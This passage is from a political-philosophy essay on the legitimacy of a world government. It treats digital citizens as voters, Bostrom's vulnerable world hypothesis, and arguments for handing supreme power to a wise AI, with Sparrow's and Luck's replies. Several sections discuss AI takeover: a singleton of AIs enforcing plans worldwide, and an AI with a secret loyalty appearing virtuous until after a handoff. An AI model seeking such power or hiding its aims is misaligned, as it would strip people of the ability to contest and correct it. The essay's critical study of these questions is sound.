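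Defenders of a world state therefore add safeguards, the most important of which is federalism. Scheuerman (2018), in *Some Skepticism About World Government-Skepticism*, says that sensible advocates have usually taken Switzerland as their model rather than a centralised nation state. Tännsjö answers Kant similarly, saying that if some laws lose force with distance, the world government should leave those matters to others. A federation could leave schools, language and family law to its members. But it could not leave them a shared atmosphere, or rules on dangerous AI that work only if they apply everywhere, and a minority could keep being outvoted on these questions.

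Even there, entrenched rights protect minorities by forbidding some things whatever the majority wants. Valentini gives slavery and murder as examples of what no vote may permit. But rights cannot settle reasonable disagreements about who should pay for what, and a majority that chose all the judges could weaken those rights through interpretation.

A regional veto is a stronger safeguard against unwanted laws, but it has a greater drawback because it can also block laws people need. If ten regions each had a veto, one region with a twentieth of the world's population could block a limit on emissions, and low-lying countries would flood even though the other nine regions had voted for the limit. Extending the veto to every region would remove the privilege Kelsen complained about, but it would make deadlock more likely. A better rule might confine vetoes to measures that target a region's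 culture or territory, and let regions only delay other laws. Some peoples would still often lose votes on common questions, as minorities within states do, but democrats usually accept this if the minority keeps its rights and can still hope to persuade others.

### World government and empire

Postcolonial critics distrust world government for historical reasons. In 1901 the novelist H. G. Wells imagined a world state growing out of a "New Republic" of English-speaking peoples. He rejected the racial theories of his day, but his plan still included a mission to civilise everyone else. B. S. Chimni argues that international economic institutions are already forming an imperial global state, and that they serve transnational capital and powerful states at the expense of the Third World. Adom Getachew describes an anticolonial alternative that combines stronger sovereign states with regional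 federations and a redistributive world economy. Glen Coulthard, an Indigenous political theorist, argues that equal recognition does not free colonised people if the coloniser sets its terms. The same objection would apply to an equal vote in a world parliament that others had designed.

But colonised peoples had their own plans for world government. The Pan-African Congress of 1945, which included Kwame Nkrumah, Jomo Kenyatta and W. E. B. Du Bois, demanded independence for Black Africa "subject to inevitable world unity and federation". Jawaharlal Nehru and Léopold Sédar Senghor supported the idea too. So the charge that a world state would be an empire applies only if some peoples write the rules and invite the rest to join later.

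A world government that grew out of an AI project could easily be of this kind. Forethought suggests that countries outside its coalition should receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, but it would be reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power because they might turn the project towards autocracy. That is a serious reason, but richer countries would again be judging the people who live under those governments unready to share in ruling the world.

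### Digital citizens

AI also creates a problem for the rule of one person, one vote. Suppose country A has 100 million citizens and country B has 50 million when they found a common parliament. B then creates 200 million digital citizens, meaning AI systems that it recognises as people with the right to vote, while A's population stays the same.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens at the founding | 100 million | 50 million |
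| Citizens afterwards | 100 million | 250 million |
| Share of power at the founding | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Share afterwards, with votes per head | 28.6% | 71.4% |
| Share afterwards, with votes fixed at the founding | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Weight of one citizen afterwards, with fixed votes | 5 | 1 |

Under per-head voting, B has made itself the majority without persuading anyone in A. If the digital citizens vote as their makers designed them to, each of B's original citizens in effect controls five votes. Every citizen still has one vote, but real influence passes to whoever can create voters fastest. Forethought notes that artificial wombs and robot child-rearing could produce the same result with biological people.

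Fixed votes prevent this takeover, since B keeps a third of the power however many digital citizens it creates. But if the digital citizens really are people with interests of their own, every citizen of B, human or digital, now counts for a fifth as much as a citizen of A. If B's digital population doubled twice more, to 800 million, a citizen of A would count seventeen times as much as a citizen of B under fixed votes, while B would have 89% of the votes if they were allocated per head.

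Forethought prefers fixed votes, weighted roughly by population at the start, and admits that the weights could become very disproportionate. Giving each country one vote would be worse, because around a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Another option is to require a majority in both the per-head count and the fixed count. In the example, B alone could win the per-head count and A alone could win the fixed count, so a law would need support from voters in both countries. That amounts to giving each country a veto, which risks deadlock.

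The parliament could also adjust the weights at intervals and require joint approval before any member creates new voters on a large scale. This seems the most promising answer, but it gives the world government power over who may come into existence as a citizen. It also requires deciding which digital minds are people. Cabrera mentions the old paradox of choosing the participants in a democracy democratically, and it would arise here in practice. A vote on whether B's digital citizens may vote could come out differently depending on whether they took part.

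## The case from necessity: one authority to prevent catastrophe

Some defenders of a world authority argue from necessity rather than from democracy. They argue that people will probably suffer a catastrophe without one, and that an authority able to prevent it may rule for that reason. Thomas Hobbes defended the state in a similar way, but did not think the argument extended to the world.

### Hobbes and the bomb

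In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them live in misery, so it is rational for them to give up their liberties to a sovereign in return for protection. Sovereigns have no common power over them either, but Hobbes thought their subjects could bear this because each state protects its people's work. States could also form leagues, which he called "profitable for the time they last". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with the first argument that a world state is unnecessary.

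Jean-Jacques Rousseau disputed his premise a century later, writing that by forming states, people had guarded against private wars only to start national wars "a thousand times more terrible". Nuclear weapons strengthened this objection, because no army could guarantee to keep them out. In 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government with a constitution approved by governments and nations, the power to settle disputes between states by judicial decision, and "sole disposition of offensive weapons". He had favoured world government before the bomb, but the danger of nuclear war gave his campaign momentum.

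In the 1990s the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that destructive technology had made states as vulnerable to one another as individuals are in Hobbes's state of nature. In 2003 Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, drew on this to argue that if vulnerability gave individuals a reason to submit to a common power, it now gives states the same reason. He added that states struggle for recognition as individuals do, and concluded that a world state is inevitable. Deudney now rejects a world state as impractical and would rather have states restrain one another. Even if Wendt is right that a world state is inevitable, that does not make it legitimate.

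Nuclear weapons did not clearly refute Hobbes's view that anarchy among states is bearable. Since 1945 most states have gone on protecting their subjects' work, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. People dispute how much of this was luck. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) cites an estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to one at between a third and a half. Kenneth Waltz, by contrast, thought the risk had always been very low. If the higher estimates are right, anarchy among states was bearable only because states were lucky.

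### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom extends the worry from nuclear weapons to technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck, not care.

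His main example is a world with "easy nukes", where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In the imagined world, a government could close its physics departments or confiscate glass and batteries, but the secret would get out, and some of the people who learned it would destroy cities.

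The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

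- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

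Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they are more than one person in a million, which would now be over 8,000 people. He estimates that halving their number would lower the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause devastation, and plausible answers span several powers of ten. Halving the group reduces it by only about a third of one power of ten, so in most cases it would not change whether there are enough of them.

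He describes several ways for a world to be vulnerable, and they call for different remedies.

| Danger | Who would cause it | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction that almost anyone can make | A few people in the apocalyptic residual | Preventive policing in every state, and global governance if some states refuse |
| A weapon that favours whoever strikes first | A few powerful states | Global governance |
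| A much worse form of global warming | Very many people, each doing slight harm | Global governance, with ordinary law enforcement |

A race to build superintelligence could belong in the second row. Bostrom notes that a leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks.

Bostrom also considers pure accidents, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet. Scientists have misjudged experiments before. In 1954 they expected an American bomb to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. But Bostrom defines this kind of vulnerability as one in which even well-coordinated people would go ahead, because they wrongly expected the benefits to outweigh the harms. A world authority could make the same mistake, and no rival could then choose to be more cautious.

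### The two remedies, and how far Bostrom endorses them

Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological development would be close to impossible and would itself be a disaster, though slowing particular dangerous technologies makes sense. He thinks changing people's motives would help only a little. That leaves preventive policing and global governance, which he thinks would together be enough to stabilise most vulnerabilities.

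He illustrates extreme policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings in real time, and officers investigate anything suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would mean an institution able to make every state comply where the stakes are highest. It could order all nuclear weapons dismantled and send inspectors, or keep its own arsenal in case someone rebuilt theirs. Such an institution could defeat most threats to itself, but it might still not be a singleton if it had no control over matters such as taxation and territory.

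Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sees this possibility as a reason for both surveillance and world government, roughly in proportion to the hypothesis's probability, but does not conclude that anyone should build either. He mostly leaves out the arguments against them and does not judge the overall balance, though he mentions that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that political progress might end if a bad ideology captured a world government. He suggests starting with smaller steps, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for laboratories, but warns that these would cover only some of the dangers.

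In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an earlier draft, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is moving the world towards easy nukes and warns against relying too much on governance. The disagreement is partly about evidence that nobody has. No technology has yet destroyed the civilisation that invented it, but this is limited evidence of safety, because nobody would have survived to observe the opposite.

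Bostrom's 2005 paper on singletons gives a broader list of problems that may be unsolvable while many independent agencies share the top level. There are four:

1. Dangerous arms races, which are costly even when they do not end in war.
2. A race to colonise space in which competitors burn up resources that everyone could have shared. Hanson had built a model that predicts this outcome if no singleton forms.
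3. Extreme inequality, if one state, group or person gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or take most of the resources.
4. Evolution towards a dystopia, if competition favours traits that make life worse. A singleton could change which traits succeed.

The third problem is unusual because the danger may itself be a singleton. Bostrom argues that a singleton created in advance might have shared the benefits more fairly. On that reasoning, the best protection against someone who seizes world power could be a world authority that people set up first. But anyone who wants to seize power before a rival does could make the same argument.

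### When necessity would give a right to rule

None of this shows that a world authority would be legitimate. Bostrom himself notes that stabilising the world need not involve "using only fully legitimate means". So far as the hypothesis goes, it would be enough if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a rescue plan on everyone else in an emergency. Getting from the danger to a right to rule takes a moral premise as well:

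1. Everyone has basic rights, such as the right not to be killed.
2. Unless some authority stands above all states, a catastrophe will probably violate the basic rights of very many people.
3. This authority would prevent the catastrophe and would respect basic rights itself.
4. An authority has the right to rule if people need it to protect their basic rights and it does protect them.
5. So this authority would have the right to rule.

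The fourth premise assumes more than it seems to. Hobbes would accept something like it, since he thought subjects owed obedience in return for protection. Simmons would reject it because it does not require consent, and Buchanan would also ask whether the authority came about through usurpation. Still, the premise is more plausible than the idea that any benefit can justify a ruler. It would not justify the rule of a despot who made everyone richer when nobody's rights had been in danger, and under it a ruler would lose the right to rule if he abused his subjects or they no longer needed him.

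It also limits which of Bostrom's four problems can count. An arms race that might kill billions clearly counts, but wasting the resources of distant galaxies does not obviously violate anyone's basic rights, even if it would be a very great loss.

People would have trouble telling whether the second premise was true. If an authority took power and no catastrophe followed, they could not easily know whether it had prevented one or whether there had never been a serious danger. Bostrom argues that the means of prevention may have to exist before the danger is visible, because a new danger might give only days or hours of warning. During the Cold War, decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, even though both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat. But an authority founded that early would have to claim a right based on necessity before anyone could show that it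 was necessary.

### A task without a ruler

Even if the danger is certain, the argument's second premise supports only the need for some authority, while its conclusion is about a particular one. If several passengers in a lifeboat can steer, the need for someone to steer does not entitle the strongest to take the tiller. Similarly, the United States, China, an AI company and a reformed United Nations might each be able to prevent an AI arms race if it had enough power, but they cannot all have the right to rule the world.

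A defender could reply that in a sudden emergency perhaps only one candidate can act in time, so people do need that one. This seems right for a short rescue. If only one government could stop a pandemic weapon tomorrow, it would be strange to make it hold a world election first. The reply is much weaker for a project that has spent years gaining a lead in AI. Such a project may be the only one able to act because it kept everyone else from catching up, and it cannot fairly base its right to rule on a situation it created. A right to stop one danger also does not include a right to control taxes and territory permanently, and governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency ended.

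So the argument from necessity needs a separate method for choosing the ruler, which could come from democratic theory. On this view, Tännsjö's combination of an elected world parliament with an argument from survival makes more sense than either part alone.

### Weaker arrangements

If people have to give up some freedom to be safe, they can reasonably object to any arrangement that takes more freedom than safety requires. Necessity can therefore justify only the least centralised arrangement that works. A single world authority would be hard to defend if treaties could provide the same safety.

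Deudney offers the most developed alternative, which he calls "negarchic". It differs from both anarchy, in which states have no common restraints, and hierarchy, in which a government stands above them. States would bind one another with restraints and obligations, in a republican and federal order with nobody at the top. For nuclear weapons, this might mean that each state reduces its arsenal and lets the others inspect it. If the restraints were tight enough to stop every defector, the arrangement might count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition. But it would have no separate ruler whose right to rule had to be justified, which is much of its appeal. The difficulty is that states would have to accept the restraints while they still distrust one another.

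Treaties have a mixed record. The Montreal Protocol phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom gives treaties and efforts against proliferation part of the credit. But the nuclear powers have not disarmed, even though he estimates that eliminating most of their weapons could have saved over ten trillion dollars. States have found it much easier to give up refrigerants than weapons that their rivals might keep. That is discouraging for treaties on AI, which governments treat as a source of both wealth and military power.

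The United States and China held talks on AI earlier in 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

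The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work. But the competition has continued. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips that same week, and that Bessent called an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

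The talks have produced a channel for communicating in a crisis and a promise about military decisions. Neither government has announced limits on the AI systems it may build, inspections of the other's projects, or penalties for breaking the promise. The channel could be valuable if an accident looked like an attack. The promise does less to reduce the incentive to strike first, since a frightened human can also order a first strike.

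It is too early to conclude that weaker arrangements have failed. The current dialogue is only a few months old, and the two governments have not yet tried inspections. Restraint may also be easier to verify for AI than for easy nukes, as long as the most capable systems need large numbers of specialised chips. But if AI able to replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, there may be no time to test each weaker arrangement. Anyone proposing a supreme authority should first explain why a treaty with inspections and joint enforcement would not be enough. So far the evidence shows that such a treaty would be hard to get, but not that it would fail, and a peaceful agreement on a world authority would be even harder to get.

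### The harm of the founding

Rousseau raised a different objection in 1756, commenting on a plan by the Abbé de Saint-Pierre for a federation of Europe. The plan gave a permanent congress power to settle all disputes between princes, and required members to take up arms together against anyone who defied it. Rousseau thought the plan perfectly rational and believed the federation would last forever if it existed for a single day. But he did not expect princes to agree to it, so he thought creating it would take a revolution, which might "do more harm in the moment than it would guard against for ages".

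Suppose the world has a 20% chance of a catastrophe this century, and a world authority would cut this to 5%. If founding the authority carries a 10% risk of an equally bad war, the total risk falls to about 15%, and the founding is worth it on these terms. If the risk of war is 20%, the total rises to 24%, which is worse than having no authority. These figures are invented, but they show that even a high risk of catastrophe does not by itself justify founding the authority, because the founding could add more risk than it removes.

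AI could make the founding either safer or more dangerous. Forethought's scenario includes disarming other military powers without bloodshed, and a project that could do that would avoid much of Rousseau's objection. But a nuclear power that expected to be disarmed soon would have a strong reason to fight before then, so trying to disarm it could provoke the first strike the project was meant to prevent. Bostrom grants that creating a singleton by force could be harmful when its opponents are powerful, and adds that trying to prevent one could be harmful too.

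A world authority could also do harm after the fighting ends. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought that a world government founded before there was enough social cohesion would need authoritarian methods to hold it together. If so, an authority created in a hurry to protect basic rights might have to violate them to survive, and it would then fail the test that was supposed to make it legitimate. The harm would be worse if later generations could not undo it.

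Rousseau's objection is to founding an authority, and it has less force once one exists. People living under a world government a century after a terrible war could not bring back the dead by abolishing it, and they might have good reason to keep it if it protected them. Nobody today is in that position, and the gratitude of survivors would not excuse those who started the war.

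## The case for rule by a wise AI, and the charge of domination

The argument from necessity does not settle who should hold supreme power. One answer is that AI should, because it could do the job better than any human. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI. Republican philosophers object that even a wise and kind ruler would be a master if nobody could resist it.

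### The case for a handoff

Adelstein expects AI to surpass people in virtue, judgement and speed. Evolution did not shape human character to be moral, whereas developers can build AI with moral aims, so he sees much less of a limit on how compassionate or scrupulous AI could become. A world with superintelligence will also face very hard problems, such as how to divide up resources in space without a wasteful race, and some may require decisions faster than any person can make them. He suspects he would already prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough to hold the office. But good answers in conversation are weak evidence of how an AI would behave with supreme power.

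He wants the AI to reason about ethics and change its mind, rather than preserve today's values. Nearly all past societies did terrible things that they considered acceptable, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. The AI should follow moral truths if there are any, and otherwise look for a compromise among the views people would reach after careful reflection. Suppose that, after such reflection, half of humanity would want to maximise total welfare, 30% would see no moral reason to create extra happy people, and 20% would want new people only if their lives were good enough. The AI would decide as a parliament would if its seats were divided among these views in the same proportions.

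Adelstein guesses that a future without moral guidance would have less than a tenth of the value of such a compromise, which in turn would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future. He sets six conditions for handing over most decisions:

- People have strong evidence that the AI has no hidden aims, either from its conduct when it could have misbehaved or from study of its internal workings.
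- It is very good at philosophy, which surveys of professional philosophers and specially designed tests could help to establish.
- It remains willing to revise its values and does not try to fix them permanently.
- Its preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- It is intelligent enough for the decisions it will make, and immensely more intelligent than people before it makes most of them.
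- It has done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and people have spent some time making major decisions in consultation with it.

No current AI meets all of these. Adelstein says that present models lack consistent preferences, and Lifland and colleagues doubt that alignment is on track. Adelstein's argument is conditional, so these failings do not refute it. Knowing whether an AI had become good at ethics is a harder problem. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He rates current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates.

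One of his proposals is a ladder, in which philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and the AIs that do best grade the next generation. In another, which comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, find out which does best on questions with checkable answers, and trust it on ethics. The ladder works only if graders can recognise philosophy better than their own, and Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, doubts that it would work well enough. Shulman's plan assumes that skill at forecasting or physics carries over to morality. Adelstein admits that it might not if being right about morality depends on starting with the right intuitions.

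### Votes, vetoes and digital minds

Adelstein has several replies to the objection that a handoff would take power away from people. He expects nearly all future beings with interests to be digital minds, so a government controlled only by humans would exclude far more beings than a handoff would. One way to hand over power would be to give digital minds political rights and let them become the majority. Humans could also keep control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AI directed the rest of the cosmos. Finally, he suspects that votes matter only because they lead to good decisions. After all, children cannot vote, and nobody thinks the public must have a say in which cancer treatments scientists develop.

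The reply about digital minds is the strongest, but it supports sharing power with AI, not handing it over. If digital minds should have votes because they have interests, then foolish ones should have votes too, and humans should keep theirs. The main case for a handoff is that AI is wiser. Giving digital minds votes also brings back the problem of citizens whose makers decide how they vote. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that companies and states can rewrite an AI's mind, and could use such voters to capture every institution. Adelstein answered that AIs under a corporation's sway would presumably not be virtuous. That is true, but an AI with a secret loyalty could look virtuous until after the handoff.

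The other replies are weaker. The division of the cosmos would last only as long as the AIs chose to respect it. Children are denied the vote only until they grow up. Cancer experts choose the means to an end their patients already share, while politics is partly about which ends to pursue.

A more cautious plan would keep AI as an adviser. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, discuss AI systems that summarise what a population thinks after reflection. They argue that these summaries should guide public debate, but warn against letting them make binding decisions. Adelstein accepts an advisory period but opposes a permanent human veto. He says that giving an amateur a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would only make Carlsen play worse, and that people would probably ignore an AI that told them to do much more for wild animals. However, chess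 players agree on what counts as winning, whereas people may not share an AI's goals. A human veto would block some good decisions, but it would also let people refuse goals they do not share.

### When a handoff would create a singleton

Handing power to AI need not create a single world authority. Adelstein's interview with Forethought covers several forms the handoff might take, including an elected "President Claude", votes for digital minds, and a gradual shift of decisions from people to machines. A hundred countries could each elect an AI president and remain rivals. Digital citizens could also live in separate states, with no state ruling the others.

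A singleton would form if one AI, or several acting under common rules, gained final control of law and force everywhere and could stop any rival from arising. To guard against power grabs, Adelstein suggests that governments could require the leading models of several companies to agree on a plan before it goes ahead, so that no company could impose its own values. If the AIs could also enforce the plan worldwide, they would together be a singleton. He also wants tight restrictions on who may build new AIs. Enforcing these in every country might require an agency that no state could resist.

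### Raz and the authority of those who know better

The philosophical theory most favourable to an AI ruler is probably Joseph Raz's "service conception", set out in *The Problem of Authority*, on which authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on reasons they already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, identifies two further conditions: getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself, and the authority must base its orders on the reasons that apply to its subjects. When these conditions hold, an order replaces the subject's own weighing of reasons, rather than just adding another consideration to weigh.

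A farmer may have good reason not to poison the river but be unable to tell how her pesticide will react with chemicals from forty other farms. If an AI can tell, and instructs her to stop using the pesticide, she does what she already had reason to do by obeying. A superintelligence could guide people in the same way in medicine, finance and the control of dangerous technology, so its authority might reach further than any current government's. It would not need an election, because consent has only a marginal role in Raz's theory. People would not have to agree with its reasons either, because Raz thinks that what someone has reason to do may not depend on their beliefs. Adelstein similarly argues that you have reason not to drink something if you would refuse it on learning that it was poisoned.

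The condition about deciding for oneself limits this authority. A wise AI might choose better careers and spouses for people than they would, but much of the value of those choices comes from making them oneself. The same could be true of politics. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues that people cannot govern themselves collectively unless those who exercise power have the authority to do so. It adds that the more an institution pervades people's lives, the more important it is that its authority comes from those people. No institution would be more pervasive than a singleton. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (Rondel, 2012) likewise denies that good results can fully explain why democratic decisions bind people.

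Raz also wrote in 2006 that the legitimacy of an authority "must be knowable to its subjects". Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work suggest the opposite, and Placani (2021) doubts that subjects can meet this requirement. But Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, gives a good reason for a similar requirement. Obeying an expert is supposed to make up for your own mistakes, and it cannot if you are just as likely to make a mistake in choosing the expert.

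Suppose you make the right decision 70% of the time, and a wise AI would be right 95% of the time. Several other AIs also claim to be wise, but they are right only 40% of the time. If you have a 60% chance of picking the wise one, obeying the AI you pick makes you right 73% of the time. If your chance is only 50%, obeying makes you right 67.5% of the time, so you would do better to trust your own judgment. These invented figures show that even if one AI were far wiser than its subjects, they could have no reason to obey the AI they picked, because they might have picked the wrong one.

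Viehoff thinks this problem is much worse for moral expertise than for practical skill. You can tell whether a shoemaker is good without being able to make shoes, because you can feel whether the shoes fit. But you can judge someone's record on moral questions only by your own moral views. People with different views will therefore pick different experts, while a government needs nearly everyone to be bound by the same one. Tests like Shulman's could show everyone that an AI was excellent at medicine and forecasting, but they would not settle whether it was right to sacrifice some present people's interests for future digital minds. On Raz's theory, then, a superintelligence could have wide authority over how to achieve shared aims, but it would have trouble establishing a general right to rule.

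### Estlund's question

The philosopher David Estlund denies that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He points out that even a doctor's right to treat you comes mainly from your consent.

Suppose eight households own a building with a leaking roof. One owner, an engineer, knows that a patch would fail within a year, but the others vote for one. She has the whole roof replaced and takes $5,000 from each neighbour's bank account to pay for it. She was right about the roof, and the neighbours may well save money in the end, but they can still complain that nobody put her in charge. If they had elected her to manage repairs, the same decision could have bound them, perhaps even if she had been wrong. She also can't tell from her knowledge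 of roofs whether the money should have been spent on a lift for a neighbour who uses a wheelchair.

In an emergency, people can have a duty to obey someone who knows what to do, as in the argument from necessity. Viehoff's example is a doctor on a plane who tells another passenger how to save someone who has had a heart attack. The passenger should obey because he already has a duty to help and the doctor knows how. But the doctor's orders concern only the rescue, whereas a government claims to decide which aims matter most.

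Estlund does not deny that some people know better than others. In the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006), he applied the fallacy to religion. If being correct gave people the right to rule, Catholics could rule everyone else so long as Catholicism was true. He thinks expertise can justify political power only if people with a wide range of reasonable outlooks could accept the claim to expertise. Some bosses can pass a test of this kind, and *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) makes clear that he thinks his question has an answer in some cases.

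Superintelligence is a harder case for this view than economists or Catholics are. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes rule by a superintelligent agent as the logical extreme of the argument for restricting political power to the competent. It cites Robert Dahl's objection that no identifiable group has ever shown the competence to be guardians of everyone else. A superintelligence might show much of that competence, and choosing it would not rank any group of citizens above the rest. But reasonable people could still doubt its moral judgement, or suspect that its makers had built in their own. Viehoff notes that critics have also questioned whether there is a principled way to decide which outlooks count as reasonable. The point about the engineer does not depend on that, because her neighbours have a complaint even if they all accept that she knows more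 about roofs.

### Sparrow's argument that a friendly AI would be a master

Estlund's question concerns how a ruler could gain the right to rule. The republican objection concerns what it is like to live under a power you cannot control. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that once computers got control, we might survive only at their sufferance, and that if we were lucky they might keep us as pets. Many researchers have since tried to make sure that a superintelligence would be friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that friendliness would not be enough, because the pets of kind owners are still pets. Drawing on Pettit, he reasons roughly as follows:

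1. An agent dominates you if it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices that you are in a position to make.
2. Power over you is arbitrary unless you and your fellow citizens can contest its use and, in the end, overthrow whoever holds it.
3. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.
4. So a superintelligence would dominate us, however friendly it was.
5. Nobody is free under domination.
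6. So even a friendly superintelligence would make us unfree.

The charge of domination rests mainly on the test of overthrow. A government must justify its actions in terms that citizens accept, and it must lose power if they remain unconvinced. An AI that asked people what they wanted and listened carefully to the answers would meet only half of this requirement. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes an image of Pettit's that makes the same point: to be free, people need open doors and no doorkeeper who could shut them with little difficulty or penalty.

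Applied strictly, the test would condemn every singleton. But a democratic singleton would still answer to voters, and it would need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate if it ignored an election. An AI ruler with a machine workforce would not need their cooperation. Adelstein suggests that an early handoff should include a legal process for humans to take back control. Sparrow could answer that this right is worth little if the AI decides whether to honour it. Accountability also depends on how well humans could oversee a ruler so much more capable than themselves.

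Sparrow argues that an AI with no wish to harm us would still dominate us if it could harm us should its wishes change. Only an AI incapable of acting against human interests would leave us free, and he doubts that anyone could build one or that it would count as a genuine agent. Fixing its motives would also be risky, because its idea of our interests might drift from ours. And whoever defined human interests for the machine would hold the kind of power that worries republicans.

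Sparrow adds Pettit's "eyeball test", which free citizens pass when they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. People living under a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to please it, as dogs please their owners. Sparrow grants that in some circumstances we should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets, but he thinks we should see this prospect as a threat and a strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence.

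### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, applies Sparrow's reasoning to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could also interfere in our choices, and we could neither control nor overthrow God. We would certainly fail the eyeball test. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should apparently hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks many people will find this conclusion hard to accept, including nonbelievers who would like God to exist. He also answers the point about agency by arguing that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun but are still agents.

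A committed republican could accept the conclusion about God, so the comparison alone does not refute Sparrow. Luck therefore also questions whether we should want to be completely free. He describes two futures in which new technology corrupts humanity, and people decide to destroy alien civilisations to protect their own luxury. In one, a friendly AI cannot act against human interests, and the attack succeeds. In the other, the AI can, and it stops the attack. The second future is better, even though the AI in it dominates humanity.

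Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as we can be while leaving room for a dominator that interferes only when it is right to do so. He compares this to parenting, citing Anca Gheaus, who argues that children need care that parents could not give without some power to dominate them, though parents should choose the least dominating arrangement they can. Luck says that if a friendly superintelligence were bad for us, the loss of freedom would not be the reason, provided the right kind of agent caused that loss. He is not especially confident that an AI would be that kind of agent.

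His position is not quite consistent. Earlier in the paper he says that the value of interference "must be weighed against the cost of compromising our freedom", which implies that losing freedom is bad even when the result is worth it. The example of the aliens supports this weaker claim. It also doesn't support general rule by an AI, because an AI that only prevented atrocities could leave taxes, schools and laws to people.

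### A wrong or a cost

If votes and self-rule matter only for their results, as Adelstein suspects, domination by a reliably good ruler neither wrongs nor harms anyone. Imagine a woman whose father could cancel any of her decisions but never would. When he dies, her life continues exactly as before. A republican would say she has gained something, because she no longer lives by his permission. Adelstein could reply that she has gained only security, since even good fathers can change. This is hard to settle, because nobody has known a ruler who was guaranteed to be good. The harm of domination by such a ruler may therefore be smaller than Sparrow assumes, but it is probably not zero, since people care about running their own lives as well as about how their lives go.

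Other goods can outweigh that loss. If the only alternative were extinction, most people would have good reason to accept a friendly AI ruler, and Sparrow's concession allows for this. Adelstein goes much further. He cites Bostrom's estimate that digital minds could outnumber humans by a quadrillion to one, and concludes that a handoff might benefit billions of beings for every human who lost a say. With numbers that large, the same reasoning could justify taking almost anything from people alive now for the sake of minds that do not yet exist, based on a guess about how an AI would treat them.

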